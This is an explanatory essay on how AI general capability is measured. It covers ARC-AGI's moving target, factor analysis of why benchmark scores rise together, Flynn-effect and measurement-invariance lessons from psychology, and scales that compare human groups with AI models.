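ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". Whenever models pass one version, the designers look for a new weakness and build the next. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but if a pass always leads to another test, what result would show that the gap has closed, or that the theory behind the tests is wrong?

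No test score can refute Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. But Chollet and ARC Prize have also made predictions, and some have failed. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced systems that generalised only to situations close to their training data, much like the lookup table. He allowed that later methods based on it might do better. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper now grants that reasoning models, which are built on such networks, have some fluid intelligence. ARC Prize also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could win the games, but acknowledged in September that Astra did not fit this expectation.

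The paper also predicts that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and an exact way to check answers, a limit it says human reasoning does not have. This prediction has not failed yet. The games cannot test it fully, because the software always shows when a player has completed a level. A better test would be an unfamiliar job whose results only an experienced person can judge. If a model without special training learned several such jobs from about as much instruction as a new employee needs, this part of the theory would be wrong.

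The design of the tests also suggests when the series should end. ARC Prize says it looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers searched hard for years and found no more such tasks, the gap between humans and AI would have closed, as far as these tests can measure it. This stopping point only makes sense if the tasks stay easy for ordinary people. But in its post on Astra, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. Few people could pass a test of either, so ARC Prize would be requiring more of machines than of people, and a model's failure would no longer show that it lacks something most people have.

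The next version could give a clearer answer than the last two if ARC Prize keeps the tasks easy for people and reports the first scores with both harnesses. So far, the best models have started near zero on each new version and then caught up, in about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five on ARC-AGI-3. The different-kind view predicts this pattern, but the designers also chose tasks that current models found hard, and the ARC-AGI-3 harness deprived models of their memory. Suppose the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 try a new set of easy but unfamiliar tasks with their normal memory. If they start near zero again, it would suggest that they had mostly learned to play one kind of game. If they do about as well as people on the first attempt, before anyone can train for the format, it would be strong evidence that they had become better learners.

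## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. For example, a model that outscores other models on graduate-level science questions will probably outscore them on programming too. Someone who holds the continuum view can interpret this pattern, called a positive manifold, as a sign of one underlying ability that improves with each generation of models. But scores would also rise together if developers worked on each subject separately and made progress in all of them.

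### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, g, explained the positive manifold in people's test scores. Factor analysis works back from correlations to hidden variables of this kind. In its simplest version, every score has two parts:

score = loading × g + remainder

Suppose all scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is then a number, normally between 0 and 1, for how strongly a test depends on g. The remainder covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. Under the model's assumptions, the remainders are unrelated to g and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through g. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 and a programming test has a loading of 0.8, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

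Researchers observe only the correlations, so they have to infer the loadings from them. Suppose a third test, of reading, has a loading of 0.7. It correlates at 0.63 with mathematics and 0.56 with programming. To find the mathematics loading, we multiply the two correlations that involve mathematics and divide by the one that does not: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. This is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.9.

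Nearly any three positive correlations will yield loadings this way, so a proper check of the one-factor model needs a fourth test. If a history test with a loading of 0.6 is added, the model requires the mathematics–programming correlation times the reading–history correlation (0.72 × 0.42) to equal the mathematics–reading correlation times the programming–history correlation (0.63 × 0.48). Both products are 0.302. If reading and history instead correlated at 0.7, perhaps because both tests use long passages of text, the first product would be 0.504 and one factor could no longer explain the correlations.

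The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. For these four tests the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of 57.5%.

Principal component analysis is a related method that makes no assumption about remainders. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance, called the first component. For two tests with a positive correlation r, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 86% if r is 0.72. But even two unrelated tests give 50%, and four unrelated tests give 25% or more, so we can't directly compare percentages from studies with different numbers of tests. Studies also differ in whether they report a share of all the variance or only of the variance that the tests have in common.

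### How strongly scores go together

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac treated AI models as test-takers. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, each with scores on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

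Some of the difference between the human and model correlations comes from noise. People get tired and can answer only a limited number of questions, so their scores are less reliable, and unreliable scores correlate less. A standard correction divides the correlation by the tests' reliability. A human correlation of 0.47 with a reliability of 0.78 becomes 0.60, while the models' 0.73 with a reliability of 0.97 becomes 0.75. The correction narrows the gap from 0.26 to 0.15.

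The choice of tests probably explains more of the correlation. Nine of the 12 tests were parts of one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. They named the factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

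The results are similar for a more varied set of tests. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their model rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's methodology notes reverse these last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

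If that is so, labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not describe separate abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They analysed 48, excluding four that barely separated the models and four whose results were too sensitive to answer format. Pairs of capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as pairs with the same label. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others.

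They also predicted which individual questions each model would answer correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave each model either one ability score for both or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two scores raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helped no more than treating two reasoning tests as separate abilities.

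In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, how a benchmark was scored predicted its results better than what it was labeled as testing. Benchmarks that used another language model to judge answers tended to produce similar results, whatever their subject. A high correlation can therefore come from a shared test format as well as a shared ability.

Scores do not always rise together, however. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at accepting harmless ones. They also did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, so smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge could exist undetected.

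### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlation between benchmarks to combine them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can only compare models over a limited range, since all weak models score near 0% on it and all strong ones near 100%. To compare models over many years, Epoch AI fits a statistical model in which each AI system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

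expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a system with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Raising capability from 150 to 160 adds only 10 percentage points because the benchmark is close to saturation. A harder benchmark would show that gain much more clearly.

The method estimates all these numbers together, which lets it compare systems that never took the same test. For example, it can compare an old model with the latest one if a model released between them shares a benchmark with each. Only differences between values are meaningful, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

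Epoch AI's index predicts most benchmark scores well, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that one dimension captures most of the differences between models. The index's median correlation with the benchmarks is 0.90, but some correlation is guaranteed because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. Epoch AI also calls the assumption of a single capability over-simplified, and says a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field.

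A capabilities index can summarise progress accurately even if that progress doesn't come from a single ability, just as a price index can track the cost of living whether prices rise for one shared reason or for many separate ones.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

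The deep world fits the continuum view, since progress on benchmarks would also improve untested abilities that depended on the same underlying ability. The contingent world is closer to the different-kind view, but even there a developer with enough money could add one ability after another until the model matched people at most things.

A third explanation lies between these two. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, with no general ability behind them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this debate to AI. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills of equal importance. A mathematics test uses 81 of them, chosen at random, and a programming test uses 64. On average, the tests will share about 52 skills. Their correlation is the number of shared skills divided by √(81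 × 64), which gives 52/72, or about 0.72.

That is the same correlation as in the one-factor example, where the loadings were 0.9 and 0.8. The two match because, when tests draw on skills at random, a test that uses a share p of the skills has the same expected correlations with other tests as one with a loading of √p on a general factor. So the one-factor model can fit almost perfectly even when no single ability exists. For a language model, the small skills might include following instructions, doing arithmetic and keeping track of a long text. Improving one of them would raise scores on many benchmarks, but not all.

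### Separating a shared ability from a shared trend

Newer models are better than older ones at most things, and this alone can produce a very high correlation between benchmark scores. Suppose a company releases four models at equal intervals, with the scores below. The trend columns give the points on the best-fitting straight line for each subject.

| Model | Programming | Trend | Difference | Mathematics | Trend | Difference |
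|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 | −1.5 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 2 | 45 | 40.5 | +4.5 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 3 | 55 | 59.5 | −4.5 | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| 4 | 80 | 78.5 | +1.5 | 90 | 85 | +5 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.97. But if we multiply together each model's two differences from the trend and add up the results, we get −7.5 − 22.5 + 22.5 + 7.5 = 0, so the correlation is zero once we remove the trend. A model that was unusually good at programming for its date was no more likely than other models to be unusually good at mathematics.

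We might see these numbers in the contingent world, with one team working on programming and another on mathematics. They could also arise in the deep world if a single ability rose steadily with each release and the differences from the trend came only from noise in the tests. We can't tell from the 0.97 or the 0 which world produced the scores.

A positive correlation after removing the trend wouldn't prove that work on one subject helps another. A rich company could hire more people than its rivals to work on every subject. Its models would then be ahead of the trend in both programming and mathematics, even if work on one never helped the other.

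In real data, removing the trend usually weakens the correlation without eliminating it. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 configurations with scores on all 12, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Zhu had written down the hypotheses and thresholds in advance. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

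Removing release date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The drop was just under the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set, but its uncertainty matters much more than the narrow miss. The 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

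Krakauer found a similar change in a smaller set of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used model size instead of release date, because the dominant factor among openly available models appeared to be a proxy for size. The numbers below for that study are the ones Zhu reports.

| Analysis | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
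| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |

Each adjustment may remove too much. Zhu points out that release date partly reflects real improvements in newer models. If a single ability has risen steadily over time, removing the time trend also removes most of the evidence for that ability.

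The link between network size and scores seems to favour the view that a general ability lies behind them, because making a network larger is one change that tends to raise scores in many subjects. But a larger network may simply absorb more of its training text, which covers thousands of subjects, and could pick up many separate skills at once without having any general ability.

Model size also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Most of the gain in that score came below about 10 billion parameters.

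### What a single factor leaves out

If a single underlying ability fully explained the differences in models' scores, only noise would remain after we removed that general factor. Epoch AI looked for other factors by running a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, as we would expect of a general factor. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the general pattern look somewhat stronger.

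The second component had large positive weights on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as simulated office work and operating a computer. It had negative weights on video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

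Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that benchmark scores rise together for contingent reasons. If a single ability determined all the scores, it should have been hard to make models exceptional at coding without making them equally exceptional at mathematics.

The evidence is weak. The second component was barely larger than what random data would produce, and its negative weight on mathematics means only that Claude did worse at mathematics than its overall level would predict, not that Claude was bad at it. When every weight in the first component is positive, the second must have some negative ones, because the method makes the two components independent. The models at both ends of the second component date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have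 a different profile.

To look for additional dimensions, Zhu hid the scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional tasks and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, and the 95% interval on the improvement excluded zero. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the extra information was not specific to professional tasks.

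This improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the single average did better, though those methods were less accurate overall. A standard test for the number of factors also found only one. That test compares each factor with what random data would produce, and with 96 configurations it can easily miss a small second factor. Zhu's results most likely mean there are several dimensions, but the first is much more important than the rest.

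In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. Many were slightly altered copies of a few original models, so they contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would. Hardy and colleagues tried to correct for this. They got the best results by combining a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. They also found that larger models could do better on one benchmark but worse on another.

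A factor specific to one benchmark could be a separate ability, as in the contingent world, or it could reflect how the questions are worded or marked. Desai and colleagues found that such details matter a great deal. These extra factors therefore rule out a world with one ability and only random noise, but they are weak evidence about how many abilities there are.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

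Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI peaked in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened as developers began to specialise. If so, recent benchmark gains would be making abilities less correlated, which would be hard to explain in the deep world. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The general factor fell most in a comparison of four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming).

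| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last figure comes from only four models. Four points can vary along at most three independent directions, and by chance the variation along one of these will usually be much larger than along the others. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests would give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer says in an appendix that the standard significance test cannot be applied to this period and that the apparent second factor is only descriptive.

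The share can also fall when the models being compared are more alike, even if the tests still measure a single ability. For example, four tests might all measure the same ability, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, each pair of tests correlates at 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94, and the first component accounts for 96% of the variance. If the standard deviation of the abilities is only 5 points, the correlation is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5, and the share is 62.5%.

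Something like this probably happened in Krakauer's data. He also calculated a general score from 0 to 100 for each model. His second period included Llama 2, which scored 0, and GPT-4, which scored 58. In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100. Some of the tests were also near their ceilings by then, which left even less difference between models.

When Krakauer added models one at a time and analysed all of them together, the first component's share stayed above 90%, reaching 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He replies that the older models in this pool hide the recent decline. This is a fair point, since the difference between very old and very new models dominates any such analysis.

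Krakauer's better evidence is a comparison that includes a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share was 92% in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that this 15-point fall must be real because models released within a few months of each other share almost no time trend. But a short period can still contain a narrower range of abilities, as in the example above, and seven models are too few to measure either share precisely. He also found a significant general factor in both periods, but that doesn't show whether the factor weakened between them.

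Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the method itself produces negative correlations. If we subtract each student's average from their five school grades, the five leftovers must add up to zero, so any above zero must be offset by others below it. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25. Krakauer's first component weighted the five tests almost equally, so we would expect an average of about −0.24 whether or not models made any trade-offs.

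The positive correlations among the leftovers are more interesting because they go against this tendency. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. That suggests one group of tests needs difficult reasoning and another needs careful step-by-step execution. The sample has only 19 models, so these groups are worth checking in new data but do not show that the general factor is splitting into separate factors.

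Zhu's later data make it unlikely that the general factor has been collapsing since 2024. Zhu found that in July 2026 the first component captured 79.4% of the total variance across 12 benchmarks, whereas it would capture a small fraction of that if the benchmarks were unrelated. Because the models and tests differ from Krakauer's, this can't show whether the factor became a little weaker or a little stronger. A proper test would run several dozen models from each period, with a similar range of abilities, on the same unsaturated benchmarks.

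### What could tell the two worlds apart

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual, checking that its questions are not in the training data, and seeing whether scores on it rise with general capability. If benchmark scores rise together because of a deep general ability, the most capable models overall should also do best on the unusual test. If they rise together only because developers work on many skills at once, there would be no particular reason to expect this, since nobody had worked on that skill.

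This is difficult because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Researchers and journalists also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so a collection of well-known examples would be biased toward the contingent world. A benchmark is also useless for this purpose if every model scores near zero, as they did when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Training a model on one skill and measuring the effect on others would be more direct, because it would change one thing at a time.

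Developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including simulated work environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, since a developer who could raise every ability at once would have less reason to buy data for each industry. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because training in those environments might also improve performance on many other tasks.

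How much the difference matters depends on the number of separate abilities. Suppose each one costs $10 million to add. A thousand would cost $10 billion, which the largest companies could afford, but a million would cost $10 trillion. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to adding abilities this way and expects broad improvement to continue in the contingent world as long as growth and investment pay for it. If the money ran short and developers had to concentrate on a few subjects, scores in the neglected subjects would level off in the contingent world but keep improving along with the others in the deep world.

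## Comparing humans and machines on the same tests

Psychologists argued about what rising test scores mean long before AI benchmarks existed. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who first documented it. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, an analysis of results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries, reports yearly gains of 0.41 points for fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and 0.21 points for crystallized intelligence (knowledge from experience and education).

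The gain on fluid intelligence tests adds up to about 20 points over 50 years. Because publishers periodically rescale IQ tests to keep the average at 100, an average adult from the start of that period would score about 80 by the standards at its end, below roughly nine in ten people. It is hard to believe that most of our grandparents reasoned that badly. People may have become much better at some things the tests require without becoming much more intelligent in general, or the same score may have come to mean something different. Either explanation could also apply when an AI model matches people's scores on a test.

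### When the same score means different things

Measurement invariance means that a given score reflects the same underlying ability in every group that takes the test. Anyone who compares two generations, or a person and a machine, by their scores assumes that it holds.

To show what happens when it fails, we can add a term to the basic factor model:

score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

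Suppose a child of average ability scores 20 on a test (the starting level), and each standard deviation of ability adds 5 points (the loading). A generation later, children see many similar puzzles at school, and the starting level rises to 23. Someone who still uses the old numbers will conclude that a child of average ability is 0.6 standard deviations above average, overestimating the child's IQ by 9 points.

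Practice can also make a person's test score a poor measure of their general ability. Most people can remember a string of about seven digits, and those who remember more tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. Memory athletes can train themselves to remember hundreds, but their scores mostly reflect the training. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this does not make them superintelligent.

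Psychologists can detect such changes by looking at several tests together. If ability rose by 0.6 standard deviations, a test with a loading of 5 should gain 3 points, one with a loading of 4 should gain 2.4, and one with a loading of 2 should gain 1.2. If only the first test gained, its starting level probably changed. A full check first requires only that the same tests depend on the same abilities in both groups. Stricter stages add equal loadings, then equal starting levels, and finally equal amounts of random variation.

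Without these checks, researchers can report trends that did not happen. A 2015 study found that French scores on a well-known adult IQ test had fallen between 1999 and 2009. But according to Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a reanalysis showed that some questions had worked differently for the two groups and found no evidence of a real decline. Beaujean (2014) argues that until someone has examined the tests themselves, a difference in average scores is only prima facie evidence about the Flynn effect. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that tests are often not invariant over time. It also suggests that researchers can now predict which questions within a single type of test will show the largest gains.

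### Whether rising IQ scores mean rising g

If people's scores rose because the general factor, g, rose, scores should have risen most on the tests that depend most on g. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) tested this by combining 11 sets of results covering 16,663 people. The correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −0.38, so scores tended to rise less on tests that depended more on g.

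This doesn't show that g stayed the same. In the invented example below, g rose by a third of a standard deviation, the unit used for all the gains.

| Test | g loading | Total gain | Part due to g | Part due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Loadings and gains correlate at −1 here, even though g rose and accounts for most of the total gains. The same gains could also have occurred with no change in g. A negative correlation therefore shows that something other than g rose, but not whether g rose too.

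Newer evidence suggests that both happened. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used data on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, tested at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. When they modelled the gains as a rise in one general factor, g, the rise was 3.1 IQ points per decade. They then allowed each of the 11 subtests in turn to depart from that pattern, and eight did. Scores on tests such as arranging pictures into a story rose more than the tests' g loadings predicted, and vocabulary scores rose less. The departures were small to moderate, but the one-factor model fitted the data poorly, so the 3.1-point estimate is uncertain.

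*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five intelligence tests for measurement invariance, meaning whether they measure the same abilities in the same way across generations. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite the study as evidence that the gains in scores between generations are not g-loaded. Failed invariance alone would be weaker evidence than that. Researchers could not read a change in g directly from the scores, but g might still have changed.

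Some psychologists call gains that do not follow g "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, partly because g is a statistical summary and other theories of intelligence also fit the data. They also point out that harm from iodine deficiency or brain injury does not follow g exactly either, yet nobody dismisses it for that reason. Similarly, a benchmark gain limited to one kind of task can be real and valuable.

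Scores can also rise unevenly on a test that passes the invariance check. Andrzejewski and colleagues studied 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same intelligence test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose in every area, by 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations, and the questions appeared to work the same way in all three years. The share of variance that a single factor explained fell from 90.8% to 89.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

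### Correlated skills without much transfer

Chess players outscore other people on tests of cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation. Chess may make people smarter, or smarter people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) tried to find out by combining results from experiments in which children learned chess or music or trained their working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods. Psychologists call a benefit to closely related tasks near transfer, and a benefit to loosely related ones far transfer.

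Children who received any of the three kinds of training scored higher, on average, in other abilities and school subjects, but the excitement of a new activity could have raised their scores, because many of the experiments compared them with a group that did nothing special. When the comparison group did some other activity, the effect of music training fell from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.03, and that of memory training from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study used such a group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even when the comparison group did another activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

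Bigand and Tillmann (2022) report that a later review reached the same conclusion for several kinds of training, in every population it covered, but they dispute the result for music. In *Near and far transfer* they reanalysed data from a 2020 paper by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect of 0.234 standard deviations. They say the original analysis left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the comparison groups. Learning music may therefore have a larger effect than Sala and Gobet thought, but the disagreement is partly about which results count as far transfer.

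These findings weaken one argument for the continuum view. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate strongly, yet practising one skill usually does little for unrelated ones. So correlations between AI benchmarks don't by themselves show that training on one kind of task improves performance on others. But the human evidence doesn't rule out such transfer in AI. Children who start chess lessons already have general abilities that the lessons may be too limited to change, while a model gets nearly all of its abilities from training.

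### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at board games, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. He explained that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so we do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes effort, so we overestimate its difficulty. The models that did well at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but could not read clocks are a later example of this pattern, which is called Moravec's paradox.

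The paradox makes it difficult to put people and machines on one scale. Suppose people score 90% on visual puzzles and 20% on a science exam, while a model scores 20% on the puzzles and 90% on the exam. On a single scale, the more capable test-taker should do at least as well on every test, but here neither does. Changing the difficulty of either test cannot remove this contradiction. A statistical program will still produce a ranking, but it will depend on how many tests of each kind are in the data.

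In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to a scale closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Average people came out as more capable than PhD-level experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which ranked as very hard on the scale because AI models had done badly on them. The experts had mostly taken science exams and had few common-sense scores to raise their position.

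Missing data caused part of this. When the lab assumed that experts would get 100% on tests where average people got over 90%, most of the expert groups moved above the average. But average people still ranked higher than they should have, perhaps because they hadn't taken the hard exams.

For its main results, the lab removed from its 38 tests eight that people find easy: ARC-AGI-1, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. The human groups then fell into a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists (educated people working outside their own field) at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5 was at 2.81. The lab estimated that the best models passed domain experts in May 2025.

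That finding holds only for the technical and scientific tests left after the lab removed those on which models were weakest relative to people. The scale therefore could not show whether those weaknesses were shrinking. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that its results were about accuracy on closed-ended test questions and did not mean that models could replace anyone.

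Calling machines' abilities jagged also takes human abilities as the standard. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision but "atrocious biosonar". The essay argues that people share one axis of ability and language models share another, because the members of each group are built alike. The two axes correlate poorly with each other.

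This is also a reason for caution about the definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses ten human abilities as a checklist. The checklist is reasonable if the goal is to match people, but a model's abilities may not divide in the same way as human ones. If they don't, even the weakest requirement for measurement invariance is not met.

### A scale with four abilities

In September 2026 the lab published a version that gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, so it no longer had to leave out the tests that people find easy. The test-takers are AI models, with each reasoning-effort setting counted separately, and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts toward the score. In simplified form, the calculation has two steps:

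1. Multiply each ability by its loading, add up the results and subtract the difficulty.
2. Convert the total to an expected score with an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score that guessing would earn.

Suppose a puzzle test loads only on fluid reasoning, with a loading of 2 and a difficulty of 1. A four-option science exam has a loading of 2 on scientific knowledge and a difficulty of 2. A person has an ability of 1.5 in fluid reasoning and 0 in scientific knowledge, and a model has 0 in fluid reasoning and 2 in scientific knowledge.

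| Test | Person's total | Person's score | Model's total | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 | 88% | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 27% |
| Science exam | 2 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 34% | 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 | 91% |

The person does better on one test and the AI model on the other, without contradiction. However, the formula assumes that strengths compensate for weaknesses. If a test depends equally on two abilities, a test-taker with ability levels of 4 and 0 gets the same score as one with 2 and 2. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability, but the calculation did not converge. The formula is therefore poorly suited to tasks on which a single missing ability means failure.

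The lab named the four abilities after the tests that depended on them most heavily. It found the following for the best models in late August 2026:

| Ability | Tests that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
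| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a visual puzzle test | Above average people, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because the best models have not taken them |

The science result is less impressive than it looks, because every model since 2023 has outscored all the human groups, and nobody would have called some of those models better scientists than the experts. On the hazardous-chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab thinks these tests mainly reward breadth of recall, and few people know a whole field in that much detail.

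The comparison with experts on fluid intelligence relies heavily on a rule the lab imposed, which assumes that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The lab's list of human scores has none from domain experts on any of the three tests that define this ability. The assumption may be true, but it is not obvious that someone with a chemistry degree would be good at grid puzzles.

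The lab needed rules like this because it had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings could fit so few scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of abilities, and adding the rule about experts did not fix this. The runs gave consistent results only after the lab also assumed that each new model in a family would tend to be better than the last. The data can outweigh this assumption, but where scores are scarce, part of the apparent progress comes from the assumption. For its forecasts, the lab mostly used models whose abilities it could estimate well.

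Despite these assumptions, the extra abilities probably capture real patterns in the scores. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than the one-ability version, and most of the improvement appeared before the lab added its assumptions.

Even then, the ten runs didn't all place people at the same level relative to the models. The table shows results from six of them. In the other four, which fit the scores equally well, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. The lab's forecast that models will reach expert level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 uses the six runs, and using the other four shifts the dates by months or years.

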